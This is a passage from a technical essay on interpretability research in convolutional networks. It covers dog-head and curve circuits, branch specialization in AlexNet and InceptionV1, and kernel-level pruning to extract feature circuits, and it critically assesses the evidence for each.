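The account depends on the weights and on the labels given to the neurons they connect. These labels are harder to justify than those of curve detectors. In his 2020 talk, Olah used the neuron mixed4b:409 as an example. Photographs of dog heads excite it, but they would also excite a snout detector with a large receptive field, or a detector for a fur texture found only on heads. Feature visualization produces a snout, eyes and fur arranged as in a head, which favours the label "dog head". For the neuron that responds to heads in any pose, feature visualization produces a geometry that no real head could have, although photographs support its label too.

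These are reasonable grounds for a label, but we learn little from them about how the neurons respond to intermediate views. Olah and colleagues suggest using a 3D model to generate pictures of a dog head from different angles. Like the drawn curves used to test the curve detectors, these pictures could show whether the left-facing neurons stop activating as the head turns right, and what happens when it faces the camera.

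Many of the weights in the article are expanded weights, so a negative weight from the left pathway to the right one may mean only that left-facing heads remove some of the right-facing neuron's excitation. That would be weaker than the subtraction in the invented example.

Olah and colleagues planned to analyse the circuit in depth in a later article and to test their theory by editing the weights. That article does not seem to have appeared. The Circuits series in the online journal Distill lists nine articles, none devoted to dog heads. The article on equivariance, published nine months after they announced the plan, shows the flipped weights but reports no edits to them. By contrast, *Curve Circuits* rebuilt curve detectors by hand.

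According to a slide headed "Edit circuits to change model behavior" in Olah's June 2020 talk, dropping the right-facing head-and-neck detector makes the network misclassify animals facing right. If the result holds up, it is the only causal evidence that the network's answers depend on one of these pathways. The slide's text doesn't include accuracy figures, the number of pictures, the method or any results for animals facing left. If left-facing animals were misclassified just as often, the neuron might simply matter for recognising animals in general.

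Even a careful version of that experiment would not test the inhibition by itself, because removing a right-facing neuron removes both its support for the final neuron and its inhibition of the left-facing pathway. To isolate the inhibition, a researcher would have to set only the negative weights between the pathways to zero. The test should use pictures with evidence for both directions at the same place. In the invented example, removing the inhibition raises the final sum for such a picture, (1, 1), from 0.128 to 2. For a clear left-facing head, (1, 0), the sum is 1 with or without inhibition, so a test on ordinary profiles could find no effect even if the account is right.

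The last step of the circuit, where the two pathways merge, has some independent support. *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* reports that networks trained to recognise objects develop neurons that respond similarly to left and right profiles of faces, as neurons in one face-selective area of the macaque brain do. In those networks the effect appears in the fully connected layers, which come after the convolutions. The paper shows that training can make responses to the two profiles alike, but not that this happens through two pathways that inhibit each other.

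### A similar merger among learned features

In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) found a circuit that resembles the union step. Two features in mixed4b, one for animals facing left and one for animals facing right, both feed a single animal-face feature in mixed4c. That feature feeds three features in mixed4d, one for dogs with fluffy white fur and two that seem to respond to dog legs. Bozoukov also reports that the features in this circuit rely most on the 5x5 parts of their modules.

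These features are directions from sparse autoencoders rather than single neurons, which should reduce problems from polysemantic neurons. Bozoukov trained each autoencoder on a whole layer, with sixteen times as many features as neurons. This version keeps the 32 largest entries of the feature list and sets the rest to zero, instead of penalising active features. An activation vector here lists all the layer's activations at one position in a picture. Each autoencoder trained on about a billion of these vectors, using the ten strongest from each ImageNet picture.

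To trace a connection, Bozoukov describes the following steps:

1. Find the activation vector most closely related to the feature.
2. Ablate that vector.
3. Find the activation vector in the next layer that changes most.
4. Find the feature in that layer most similar to the changed vector.

The last step uses cosine similarity, which for two vectors u and v is u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖). It equals 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, whatever their lengths.

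This procedure is useful for finding candidate connections, but it is weak evidence that they exist. An activation vector usually contains many features, and ablating it removes all of them, so the change in the next layer may not come from the left-facing feature. The procedure then uses cosine similarity to pick the feature that best matches the changed vector, but even the best match may be poor. A stricter test would subtract only the left-facing feature's contribution and record how much each feature in mixed4c rises or falls.

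The direction of the change matters because Bozoukov does not report the signs of the connections. The link from animal faces to dog legs, for example, could be excitatory or inhibitory. What the middle feature responds to is also somewhat unclear, because the circuit diagram's caption describes it as a detector for animal faces, while the main text describes animals near the bottom of the picture.

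The result therefore supports one part of the 2020 account, since features for the two directions exist in mixed4b and seem to converge in mixed4c, where Olah and colleagues placed the union. Bozoukov did not test whether the left-facing and right-facing features inhibit each other, or whether the weights are arranged to detect heads on the correct side. Bozoukov also found other features in mixed4c that still respond to animals in a particular orientation or position, so the merger is incomplete. Those features could carry the animal's direction past this layer.

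## Branches that specialize without being told to

Training produced separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads without any boundary in the architecture between them. In a branched network, the designer sets such boundaries before training by deciding which neurons can receive input from which. Features of one kind often form in the same branch, even though the designer does not decide what each branch will compute. Researchers call this branch specialization.

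### The two halves of AlexNet

The earliest known example arose by accident from a hardware limit. Graphics processors had little memory in 2012, so AlexNet's designers divided the network between two of them, and each processor stored and computed only its own half, as *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains. The first layer has 96 filters, 48 on each processor. According to the layer table in *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017), each of the 256 filters in the second layer takes input from only 48 maps. Each filter covers 5 by 5 positions, so the layer has 256 × 25 × 48 = 307,200 weights, half as many as an undivided layer would need. *Deep Roots* (2016) reports a reduction of about 57% in connection weights over the whole network.

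The halves had the same design and saw the same pictures. After training, one half's first layer contained black-and-white Gabor filters, and the other's contained low-frequency colour detectors, which respond to broad areas of colour. Krizhevsky and colleagues could see this directly in the weights, because first-layer weights apply to the red, green and blue values of pixels. Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021) used feature visualization in *Branch Specialization* to show that the division continues in the second layer, after which the halves exchange information.

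The same division appears when researchers retrain AlexNet, when they split the first few layers of other architectures in two, and when they train those networks on Places, a collection of photographs of scenes. Voss and colleagues call it "surprisingly robust", but they don't say how many networks they trained, so the failure rate is unknown. AlexNet's later layers also have separate halves, but the pattern there is a faint one of dozens of small clusters of neurons, each in one half. The team found it hard to be sure they weren't seeing patterns in noise.

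### Counting features in InceptionV1

Specialization is easier to see when a branch holds only a small part of a layer. In mixed3a, the branch with 5x5 filters has 32 of the 256 neurons, and Voss and colleagues found that it contains all nine of the layer's detectors for black-and-white versus colour. In mixed3b, the 5x5 branch has 96 of the 480 neurons and contains all 30 curve-related features, including the curve detectors, double curves, circles and spirals. It also has more than its share of detectors for boundaries, eyes and fur, many of which use some of the same simpler features as the curve features do.

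If every neuron had an equal chance of ending up anywhere in its layer, about one of the nine colour detectors and six of the 30 curve features would be in the 5x5 branches. The chance of finding all of them there is

(32/256)⁹ = (1/8)⁹ ≈ 7.5 × 10⁻⁹

for the colour detectors, or about 1 in 134 million, and

(96/480)³⁰ = (1/5)³⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻²¹

for the curve features. These products treat each neuron's position as independent of the others. That is not quite right even for random placement, since two neurons can't occupy the same slot. Taking this into account lowers the chances further, to about 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ and 1.7 × 10⁻²³.

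A more serious problem is that related neurons may not be independent. The curve detectors are rotated copies that take the same inputs, so whatever draws one into a branch probably draws the rest. If the 30 features were really five families that each had to stay together, the chance would be (1/5)⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. The calculation therefore rules out neurons landing in branches one by one at random, but its tiny result doesn't measure how strong the specialization is. A less serious problem is that Voss and colleagues noticed the pattern while browsing neurons, which gave them many chances to find a coincidence. Even if they had looked at a thousand combinations of category and branch, the chance of a coincidence as extreme as the nine colour detectors would be below 1 in 100,000.

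Counting neurons can make the boundary between branches look sharper than it is, because even the learned curve features extend beyond the 5x5 branch. Gorton had assumed that each feature would stay in the branch with the most suitable filter size, but later reported that sharing across branches was much more significant than expected.

### Branching or filter size?

The 5x5 branches are separated from their neighbours, but they also have the largest filters. A larger filter can cover more of an arc, so curves might gather there because of filter size alone.

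Voss and colleagues reply by comparing mixed3a with mixed3b, adjacent layers that work at the same scale and contain fairly similar features. They argue that if filter size were the whole explanation, curves should also appear in the 5x5 branch of mixed3a, and colour detectors in the 5x5 branch of mixed3b, but neither happens.

This is a good argument against filter size as the only cause, but size could still contribute. Neurons in mixed3b can build on the lines and early curves that mixed3a computes, so a large filter may be useful for different things in the two layers. AlexNet is better evidence that branches can specialize without a difference in filter size, since its two halves use filters of the same size. To test this in InceptionV1, someone could retrain it with equal filter sizes in all branches and see whether the curves still gather in one of them.

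### How training could separate the branches

Voss and colleagues suspect that a feedback loop makes branches specialize. Each 5x5 branch in InceptionV1 has a narrow bottleneck followed by 5x5 filters. If the bottleneck happens to pass on slightly more information about colour than about edges, a 5x5 filter in that branch can reduce the network's error faster by comparing colours than by looking for curves, so training pushes it towards colour. Once several filters use colour, the bottleneck becomes more useful by passing on even more of it. The team offers this as an intuition and did not test it, for example by following the branches during training.

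The loop explains why a branch would become more uniform, but not why its neighbour would choose something else. Brokman and Gilboa (2022), in *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition*, supply a possible reason. They study networks whose branches have identical designs and differ only in their random starting weights. The output is the sum of the branch outputs, f(x) = v₁(x) + v₂(x) + … + v_M(x). For a single output with target y and the loss ½(f(x) − y)², the gradient for a weight w in branch k is

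∂L/∂w = (f(x) − y) · ∂v_k(x)/∂w.

The first factor, called collaborative, is the error of the whole network and is the same for every branch. The second, called distributive, depends only on branch k. Suppose the target is 1 and one branch already outputs 0.9 while the others output 0. The shared error is −0.1, rather than the −1 it would be if every branch output 0, so this example changes the other branches only a tenth as much. Training therefore does little to teach them what the first branch can already do.

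Brokman and Gilboa then trained a network of 16 small branches, each with about 80,000 parameters, on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Some branches specialized in particular classes, and others fell almost silent. Branches also specialized within classes. The pictures that gave one branch its highest confidence were mostly close-ups of the heads of horses, deer and large birds, while those for another showed whole bodies. In a toy problem with a single numerical input, the number of active branches stayed nearly constant as the researchers added more branches.

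They also try to explain why the division lasts, using the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how changing one weight alters the gradient for another. An entry for weights in two different branches contains the distributive factor of one of them. If that factor is zero for most weights and pictures at the end of training, a small change in one branch hardly alters the gradients in the others, and each branch can settle independently. As expected, nearly all the large entries in the Hessian measured for the first-layer weights of the CIFAR-10 network were inside blocks that correspond to single branches.

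Brokman and Gilboa acknowledge that the general argument is still a conjecture. It assumes that the trained network doesn't fit most of its data perfectly. For data it does fit perfectly, the collaborative factor alone makes the gradient zero, so the distributive factor can have any value. The analysis also doesn't predict which features will group together, so it cannot explain why AlexNet repeatedly separates colour from edges.

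### Hidden branches in ordinary layers

One possible explanation for that regularity is that the Gabor filters and colour detectors in ordinary layers already form two loosely connected groups, and a branched architecture merely gives each group its own branch. Voss and colleagues looked for such groups in the weights between the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, which have no branches.

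They used singular value decomposition (SVD), which rewrites a table of weights as a sum of simple patterns, from the largest to the smallest:

|W| = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The vertical bars mean that every weight is first replaced by its absolute value. Each u contains a score for every first-layer neuron, each v contains one for every second-layer neuron, and σ is the size of the pattern. Neurons with similar scores tend to connect to the same neurons in the other layer.

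An invented example shows why the absolute values matter. Two edge filters and two colour filters feed two later neurons, one for shapes and one for colours.

| First-layer filter | Weight to shape neuron | Weight to colour neuron | Score in u₁ from W | Score in u₁ from \|W\| |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge filter 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Edge filter 2 | −0.9 | 0.1 | −0.70 | 0.69 |
| Colour filter 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
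| Colour filter 2 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

With the original signs, the two edge filters are at opposite extremes because one excites the shape neuron and the other inhibits it. Taking absolute values gives them the same score, well away from the colour filters. The aim here is to find strongly connected neurons, so a strong inhibitory connection counts as much as a strong excitatory one.

In InceptionV1, the largest pattern separated colour from black-and-white, whether the network was trained on ImageNet or Places. The next largest seemed to follow frequency, meaning how finely a filter's pattern alternates. Voss and colleagues therefore predicted that a first layer with more than two branches would also divide by frequency. They trained a small ImageNet network with four, and got a high-frequency black-and-white branch, a mid-frequency branch that was mostly black-and-white, a mid-frequency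 colour branch and a low-frequency colour branch. This is better evidence than a pattern found afterwards because they made the prediction first, but they tested only one network, and people judged its filters by eye.

SVD always finds a largest pattern, however weak the grouping, so the test doesn't show how separate the groups are. Other researchers have measured this by dividing neurons into clusters and comparing the weights inside the clusters with the weights between them. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) found that large ImageNet classifiers divide into clusters more cleanly than 99 out of 100 copies with shuffled weights. But a network can pass that test without having very separate clusters. In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) divided a network trained on CIFAR-10 into two clusters and found that about 60%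 of the sum of its squared weights lay inside them, against 50% for a random division. If ordinary layers contain hidden branches, those branches are probably much more connected to each other than the two halves of AlexNet are.

### Residual blocks as branches

Explicit branches have become less common since InceptionV1, but residual networks may contain them in another form. A residual block adds its output to its input instead of replacing it. Two successive blocks, F₁ and F₂, compute

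x₁ = x₀ + F₁(x₀)

x₂ = x₁ + F₂(x₁) = x₀ + F₁(x₀) + F₂(x₀ + F₁(x₀)).

In the last expression, the two blocks are separate terms in a sum. The second block's input still includes the first block's output, which would not be the case for a true branch. But if the second block's output depends little on that contribution, x₂ is approximately x₀ + F₁(x₀) + F₂(x₀), and the blocks behave like two branches with the same input.

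Voss and colleagues report that blocks typically specialize in very deep residual networks, such as the 152-layer ResNet-152. They suggest that a block's exact position matters less in such deep networks, which makes the blocks more like parallel branches than successive steps. They give no counts like those for InceptionV1, so the evidence for specialization is much weaker here. If the blocks do specialize, the neurons inside them should be easier to interpret than the running sum, where the outputs of all the blocks overlap.

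### Features in the later branches

Polysemantic neurons make counts like those for mixed3b difficult in the middle of InceptionV1. Voss and colleagues thought the 5x5 branch of mixed4a specialized in complex shapes and three-dimensional geometry, but they lacked a full classification of the layer's neurons. Bozoukov later studied branch specialization in mixed4a through mixed4e, using the sparse autoencoders that also produced the animal-face circuit.

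The examples support the guess about mixed4a. In mixed4b, the 5x5 branch mainly contributes to features for animals in particular poses or positions, and in mixed4c it contributes to both these and more general animal features. By mixed4d and mixed4e, the features seem specific to species, including particular kinds of dog. This order suggests that successive 5x5 branches build on one another, although each module mixes all its branches before the next module begins. Colour features in mixed4d rely largely on the branch with 1x1 filters.

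Bozoukov measures how much of a feature's direction lies in a branch by the branch's share of the direction's norm, or length. For the animal-face feature in mixed4c, the 5x5 branch's share is about 40%, which Bozoukov treats as specialization. Whether it is depends on whether the share is of the length or the squared length, which Bozoukov doesn't specify. The branch has 64 of the layer's 512 neurons, so a direction spread evenly over all of them would have 12.5% of its squared length in the branch, but √0.125, or about 35%, of its length. A 40% share is therefore about three times the even share if it is measured in squared length, but barely above it if measured in length.

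Bozoukov also shows two-dimensional maps of the learned features, in which the mixed4b and mixed4c features form similar rings. Such maps can distort distances, so the similar rings are weak evidence that the branches do similar work. The paper presents examples and plots but doesn't classify all the features or calculate how often such concentrations would arise by chance. Its description of each branch is plausible, but it doesn't show how many features fit that description.

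### Removing a group to see what it does

The evidence from AlexNet and InceptionV1 shows where features are, but not what the network would lose without a particular branch. Recent studies of other networks have tested specialization more directly, and their results suggest that function can't be reliably inferred from structure.

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built toy networks from two groups of 25 neurons. Each group saw one handwritten digit, and the task required them to exchange only about one bit of information. Béna and Goodman varied the number of connections between the groups and measured specialization in three ways, including removing a group and testing how well the rest of the network could identify each digit. Specialization stayed weak even with only about a tenth of the possible connections between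 the groups, and rose sharply only when there were almost none. It was stronger when resources were scarce and the two inputs were statistically independent. All branches of an InceptionV1 module see the same maps, which is like letting both groups see both digits. In that case, the groups specialized mainly when a single group was too small to handle both digits. A narrow branch that reads separable properties, such as colour and edges, would fit these conditions well.

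Golechha and colleagues tried to separate a network into four clusters by rewarding small weights between them during training on CIFAR-10. They then switched off one cluster at a time, or all but one. One cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognizing trucks. But arbitrary clusters in an ordinary network also specialized in classes. Training for separation made the circuits smaller but did not increase specialization.

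*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) shows that an ablation needs a comparison with an ordinary network. The researchers divided the last hidden layers of a small classifier into four groups that compete for each picture, so that only the group with the strongest activation stays on. Training rewards a clear winner for each picture and equal use of the groups overall, but does not specify which classes belong together. They assigned each class to the group that won most often on its pictures, removed one group at a time, and compared how much accuracy fell on that group's classes and on all the others. In the table, mutual information measures how much the winning group reveals about the class, and accuracy losses are in percentage points.

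| Layer | Network | Mutual information | Loss on own classes | Loss on other classes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second hidden layer | Competing groups | 0.615 | 22.38 | 11.39 | 10.99 |
| Second hidden layer | Ordinary | 0.049 | 32.22 | 21.64 | 10.58 |
| Third hidden layer | Competing groups | 0.307 | 27.32 | 9.17 | 18.15 |
| Third hidden layer | Ordinary | 0.095 | 19.90 | 13.13 | 6.77 |

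In the second hidden layer, competition made the winning group more than twelve times as informative about the class, but the gap after ablation hardly changed. An arbitrary block of neurons in the ordinary network was almost as selectively important for its classes as a group in the competitive network. Competition made a clear difference to the ablation gap only in the third layer, where it raised mutual information less than in the second. The ablation results come from a single training run of each network, so small differences could be noise.

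The pictures a network sends to a branch can be a misleading guide to what that branch responds to. Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2026), in *Beyond Routing*, studied convolutional networks in which a small router picks two of several branches for each picture. Over ten training runs for each network size, the branches consistently divided animate from inanimate things, a consistency similar to AlexNet's. One branch appeared to specialize in deer. When the researchers bypassed the router and ran a more varied set of photographs through every branch, that branch responded most to grainy, finely detailed textures, which the deer pictures shared.

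Suppressing some groups of units impairs mainly one ability. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026), suppressing the 10% of units in a vision encoder that were most selective for faces impaired face recognition, while suppressing the regions for bodies, scenes or objects left it almost intact. That model's units lie on a sheet where similar units cluster, so we can't tell from this result whether an ordinary classifier would develop such a region.

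In an ordinary layer, the separate groups may consist of combinations of neurons rather than individual neurons. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tried to separate the content of pictures from their artistic style in Swin-Base, a vision transformer. Sorting the neurons into two sets failed. A picture's nearest neighbours according to the style neurons were only 1.1 times as likely to share its style as its neighbours according to the content neurons. When the researchers allowed any invertible linear recombination of the neurons, the ratio rose to 16.1. A branch boundary encourages features to line up with particular neurons. An ordinary layer has no such boundary, so searching neuron by neuron could miss a real division. Saha and colleagues checked which pictures each set of directions groups together and which brain areas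 it helps to predict, but not what the vision models lose without it. They say the missing experiment is to remove the content directions and check whether the model stops recognising objects but can still judge textures.

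## Cutting a network down to the part that computes one feature

The researchers who traced the curve and dog-head circuits followed the largest weights and left most of the others unexplained. In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) use an algorithm to choose the weights instead. They pick one feature, remove as many of the connections behind it as they can, and check whether it still responds to pictures as before. The remaining connections form a circuit that runs from the pixels to the feature. This circuit works on its own, so comparing its activations with the original network's measures how much the simplification loses.

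### Scoring every kernel

A kernel is the small grid of weights that connects one neuron to one neuron in the next layer, so a filter with 192 input maps has 192 kernels. Engineers who prune networks to make them faster usually remove whole filters, but Hamblin and colleagues' algorithm removes individual kernels, since each one corresponds to a line in a circuit diagram.

Let f(x) be the target's activation on picture x, and g(x) its activation after pruning. The best circuit with at most k kernels is the one that minimises

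Σₓ |f(x) − g(x)|.

Every kernel either stays exactly as it was or becomes zero. There is no retraining, since the aim is to find a circuit that the network already contains. Trying every possible set is out of the question, because there are about 4 × 10⁴³ ways to choose 13 kernels from 12,864. The algorithm therefore takes a shortcut:

1. For each picture, estimate how much the target would change if each kernel alone were missing.
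2. Add up each kernel's scores over all the pictures.
3. Keep the k kernels with the highest totals and set the rest to zero.
4. Run the pictures through the pruned network and compare the target's activations with the originals.

The team tested two basic scores. ActGrad uses the kernel's output a, which is the map of values that the kernel adds to its neuron's sum. SNIP uses the kernel's weights w:

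ActGrad = average over positions of |a · ∂f/∂a|

SNIP = average over the kernel's weights of |w · ∂f/∂w|.

SNIP and ActGrad both multiply a value by its gradient, as in ordinary attribution, and then take the absolute value, so a strongly inhibitory kernel scores as high as a strongly excitatory one. Without the absolute values, a · ∂f/∂a summed over positions would equal w · ∂f/∂w summed over weights, because a kernel's output is proportional to its weights. The scores differ mainly because the gradient for a weight combines the effects at every position, which lets opposite effects cancel. SNIP can therefore give a low score to a kernel that raises the target in one place and lowers it in another, while ActGrad counts both effects.

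Both scores estimate the effect of removing one kernel from an intact network, but the algorithm removes thousands. A third method, FORCE, deals with this by applying SNIP in rounds. It prunes some kernels, recalculates the scores in the pruned network, and prunes again. Hamblin and colleagues used ten rounds, each keeping the same fraction of what was left. Getting from 12,864 kernels to 13 would mean keeping about half each time. But each round is meant to preserve the previous round's network instead of the original, so errors can accumulate.

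### How few kernels are enough

The team tested these scores on AlexNet, VGG11, InceptionV1, ResNet18 and a second AlexNet, fine-tuned with a penalty that pushes kernels towards zero. The penalty lowered that network's ImageNet accuracy from 56.55% to 53.03%. In each network they chose 60 random filters from the third convolutional layer onwards and scored the kernels on 2,000 ImageNet pictures, two per class. They then built circuits of 13 sizes, from 99% to 0.1% of the kernels that lead to each filter. For comparison, they pruned kernels at random and by the average size of their weights.

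The three gradient methods did about equally well, with ActGrad slightly ahead at some sizes, so FORCE's extra rounds brought no clear benefit. All three worked better than pruning by weight size, even in the penalised AlexNet. This makes sense because even a large weight matters little to the target if the neuron it feeds has little effect on the target.

Some features need far fewer kernels than others. When Hamblin and colleagues applied ActGrad to all 896 filters in AlexNet's last three convolutional layers, every filter in the penalised version kept a correlation above 0.99 after half of its kernels were removed. Results varied more in smaller circuits, and some filters hardly changed even with 0.1% of their kernels left. But in the penalised network, 5.7% of circuits had no unbroken route from the pixels to the target when 1% of the kernels remained, and 80.7% had none at 0.1%.

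The 56th filter in AlexNet's third convolutional layer, conv3:56, has 12,864 upstream kernels, but a circuit with only 13 of them still produced activations highly correlated with the original filter's. The whole circuit fits in one diagram, and its strongest connections detect a magenta dot in the middle right of the filter's window. The feature visualization of the original filter suggests something much more complicated.

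"Correlated" is weaker than it may sound. The team measured the absolute value of Pearson's correlation, which ignores scale, offset and even direction. In this invented example, both circuits get a perfect score:

| Picture | Original neuron | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No magenta | 0 | 5.0 | 3 |
| Faint magenta dot | 2 | 5.2 | 2 |
| Bright magenta dot | 4 | 5.4 | 1 |

Hamblin and colleagues accept this because a simple rescaling recovers the original activations. But the next layer in the network doesn't do this rescaling. Circuit A would send it a strong signal for a picture with no magenta, and circuit B would respond most to the wrong pictures. A circuit with a high correlation retains the information in the feature but may still be a poor replacement for the feature inside the network.

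### Terriers and metal cylinders

Pruning can also test competing explanations of a polysemantic neuron. The filter conv5:9 in the penalised AlexNet responds strongly to terrier faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. The neuron may detect a visual pattern that the two share but people overlook, or two separate computations may end in the same neuron. If there is only one computation, pruning should not be able to remove the response to cylinders while keeping the response to terriers.

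Hamblin and colleagues found the neuron by an automatic search. For each filter, they took the 300 image patches that activated it most, each from a different picture, and checked whether the whole layer's activations on those patches formed clusters. For conv5:9 the activations did form clusters, so the layer as a whole separates terriers from cylinders even though this neuron responds to both.

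The team then pruned one subcircuit using only the terrier patches and another using only the cylinder patches, each to 70 sizes from 50% to 0.5% of the kernels. This time they measured the average difference from the original activations, divided by the mean of those activations, so a change of scale counted as an error. Each subcircuit preserved the response to its own category down to small sizes and lost the response to the other category much sooner.

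The team measured the overlap between two subcircuits by dividing the number of kernels they shared by the number in at least one of them. The overlap is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits that share no kernels. The terrier and cylinder subcircuits used largely the same kernels in the first layer and then diverged.

As a control, the researchers split the same patches at random, so that each half contained both terriers and cylinders. The two subcircuits worked equally well on both halves and overlapped heavily in every layer. The separation therefore depends on what the pictures show, and not just on pruning with two different sets. The subcircuits for another neuron, which responds to monkey faces and written text, separated in the same way.

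The overlap between circuits in the first layer is less informative than their divergence in later layers. In a test on 20 other features of the same network, ActGrad circuits with 10% of the kernels still contained almost all the first-layer kernels. Rescaling the scores within each layer reduced that share to between 35% and 60%. Two circuits that each keep 95% of a layer have an overlap of at least 0.9 there regardless of what they compute, so some of the first-layer overlap may come from the scoring method.

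Later researchers have split such neurons without discarding anything. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) studied a ResNet-50 neuron that responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers. They calculated how much each neuron in the previous layer contributed to it for each class, and the two lists of contributions had a cosine similarity of only 0.47. They then made one copy of the neuron for each class and deleted the incoming weights that mainly served the other class. A third copy corrected for weights that now counted twice, so the network's output stayed the same.

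Across all the neurons split in that layer, the new neurons averaged 114% and 125% of the original activation on their own class, and −9% and −21% on the other. The figures exceed 100% because the original neuron's weights partly cancel each other. On pictures of one class, the weights that serve the other class slightly inhibit the neuron.

This method needs class labels. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) instead groups a neuron's strongest activations by which earlier neurons caused them, and divides the incoming weights among one new unit per group. The units add up exactly to the original neuron. In the vision transformer DINOv2, accuracy stayed at 84.3%, while sparse autoencoders and other approximate methods lost up to 7 percentage points. Both splitting methods go back only one layer, so they don't show how the terrier or clock computation starts from the pixels.

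### Arcs and corners

Hamblin and colleagues also analysed AlexNet's filter conv4:53, which responds to concentric circles and appears to have a single meaning. They drew quarter-circle arcs of different sizes and angles and recorded the activation at the centre of the filter's map. The activation was positive for most arcs, with regular peaks across both size and angle.

They then chose the arc at one peak and pruned a subcircuit to preserve only the neuron's response to that arc. The subcircuit also responded to larger and smaller arcs at the same angle, but no longer to arcs at other angles. A second subcircuit, pruned for a different angle, responded to arcs at that angle but not at the first, and the overlap between the two subcircuits was below 0.1. The neuron seems to recognise a circle by combining separate computations for curves in different directions, much as InceptionV1 builds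 circle detectors from curve detectors.

The sides of a right-angled corner can be tangent to an arc at its ends, so the corner might partly excite the neurons that detect the arc. A circle-selective neuron would need to counteract this excitation. The team tested this by replacing the arcs with corners, and the neuron's activation was negative at every size and angle. Subcircuits pruned for particular corners reproduced this inhibition at all sizes, and the subcircuits for two different corner angles again had an overlap below 0.1.

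Each corner subcircuit also inhibited the neuron when the corner was turned by 90 degrees. Hamblin and colleagues suggest that convolution is the reason. A corner consists of two perpendicular lines, and turning the corner by 90 degrees has the same effect as sliding one of them. Since a filter detects its line wherever the line appears, a subcircuit that responds to the two lines will respond to all four corners they can form.

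The negative activations are good evidence that corners inhibit this neuron, and the subcircuits show which kernels are enough to reproduce the effect. Neither shows whether those kernels are necessary for the neuron to reject squares. Testing that would require removing them from the full network and checking whether corners begin to excite the neuron.

### Kernels and neurons as parts

Two circuits can share few kernels and still use the same neurons. Suppose neurons A and B both feed neurons C and D. One circuit uses the kernels A→C and B→D, and another uses A→D and B→C. They share no kernels but contain the same four neurons. The arc subcircuits could therefore share many neurons and differ mainly in how they connect them. A neuron-level circuit can't represent this difference, because keeping a neuron usually means keeping all its connections to the other neurons in the circuit.

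Neuron-level methods can still draw connections, but some leave out inhibition. *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) counts two neurons as connected if silencing the earlier one lowers the later one's activation and many of the same pictures excite both. For one photograph of a scoreboard, this produced 17 circuits in ResNet-50, including ones for flags, a clock and the sky. But the method sets negative effects to zero to focus on positive relationships. It would leave out the connection from whiskers to the dog-head neuron in the invented example, because silencing the whiskers raises that neuron's activation. It would also leave out the inhibition from corners in the circle detector.

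*EXP-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025) loses the sign in another way. It first reduces a picture to the few pixels that preserve the classifier's answer. In one example, about 5% of the pixels were enough to raise ResNet-18's confidence in the correct dog breed from 0.26 to 0.53. The method then keeps the most active neurons in each layer and measures the strength of a connection as the sum of its absolute weights multiplied by the earlier neuron's activation. This makes excitation and inhibition look alike, so the resulting diagram shows where activity is strong but not which neurons worked against the answer.

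Kernels have no exact counterpart in a transformer, where *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) instead selects connections between components through the running sum.

### Does the full network use the same path?

A pruned circuit can match a feature's activations through a route the full network does not use. Suppose two earlier neurons have activations a = 2 and b = 3. Neuron P computes ReLU(a), neuron Q computes ReLU(a − b), and the target adds P and Q.

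| Network | P | Q | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Without P and the connection from b to Q | removed | 2 | 2 |

The target's activation is the same in both networks. In the full network it comes entirely from P, but in the pruned network it comes from Q, which was inactive until pruning removed its inhibition.

Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, showed that this can happen on a large scale. They designed an algorithm to remove active neurons first while preserving the network's response. When it had cut VGG-16 to 10% of its neurons, about 69% of those left had been silent in the full network. For a published pruning method not designed to do this, the figure was about 8%.

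ActGrad is partly protected against this problem because it calculates its scores in the full network, where a kernel that feeds a silent neuron has a gradient of zero. For a single picture, it favours kernels that were in use. But a circuit for 2,000 pictures may keep a kernel because of one picture and then use it wrongly on another. FORCE is more vulnerable because it recalculates its scores after pruning has changed which neurons are active. Hamblin and colleagues don't report a direct check, which would compare the activations of both the target and the neurons inside the circuit with their values in the full network.

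There may also be more than one valid circuit. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched the language model GPT-2 for circuits that choose which of two names correctly completes a sentence. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96, an overlap of 4.1%, yet both chose the correct name every time.

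When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit from the full model, accuracy fell to 46.2%, about chance, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's connections remained. So a circuit can be sufficient by itself, and removing it can reduce accuracy to chance, even if it isn't the only circuit that can do the task. If image classifiers behave similarly, the low overlap between the two arc subcircuits is weak evidence that they do different things. Stronger evidence is that each lost its response to the other's angle. The random split of terriers and cylinders doesn't rule out alternative circuits either, because it applies the same scores to similar pictures and involves no search for a different solution.

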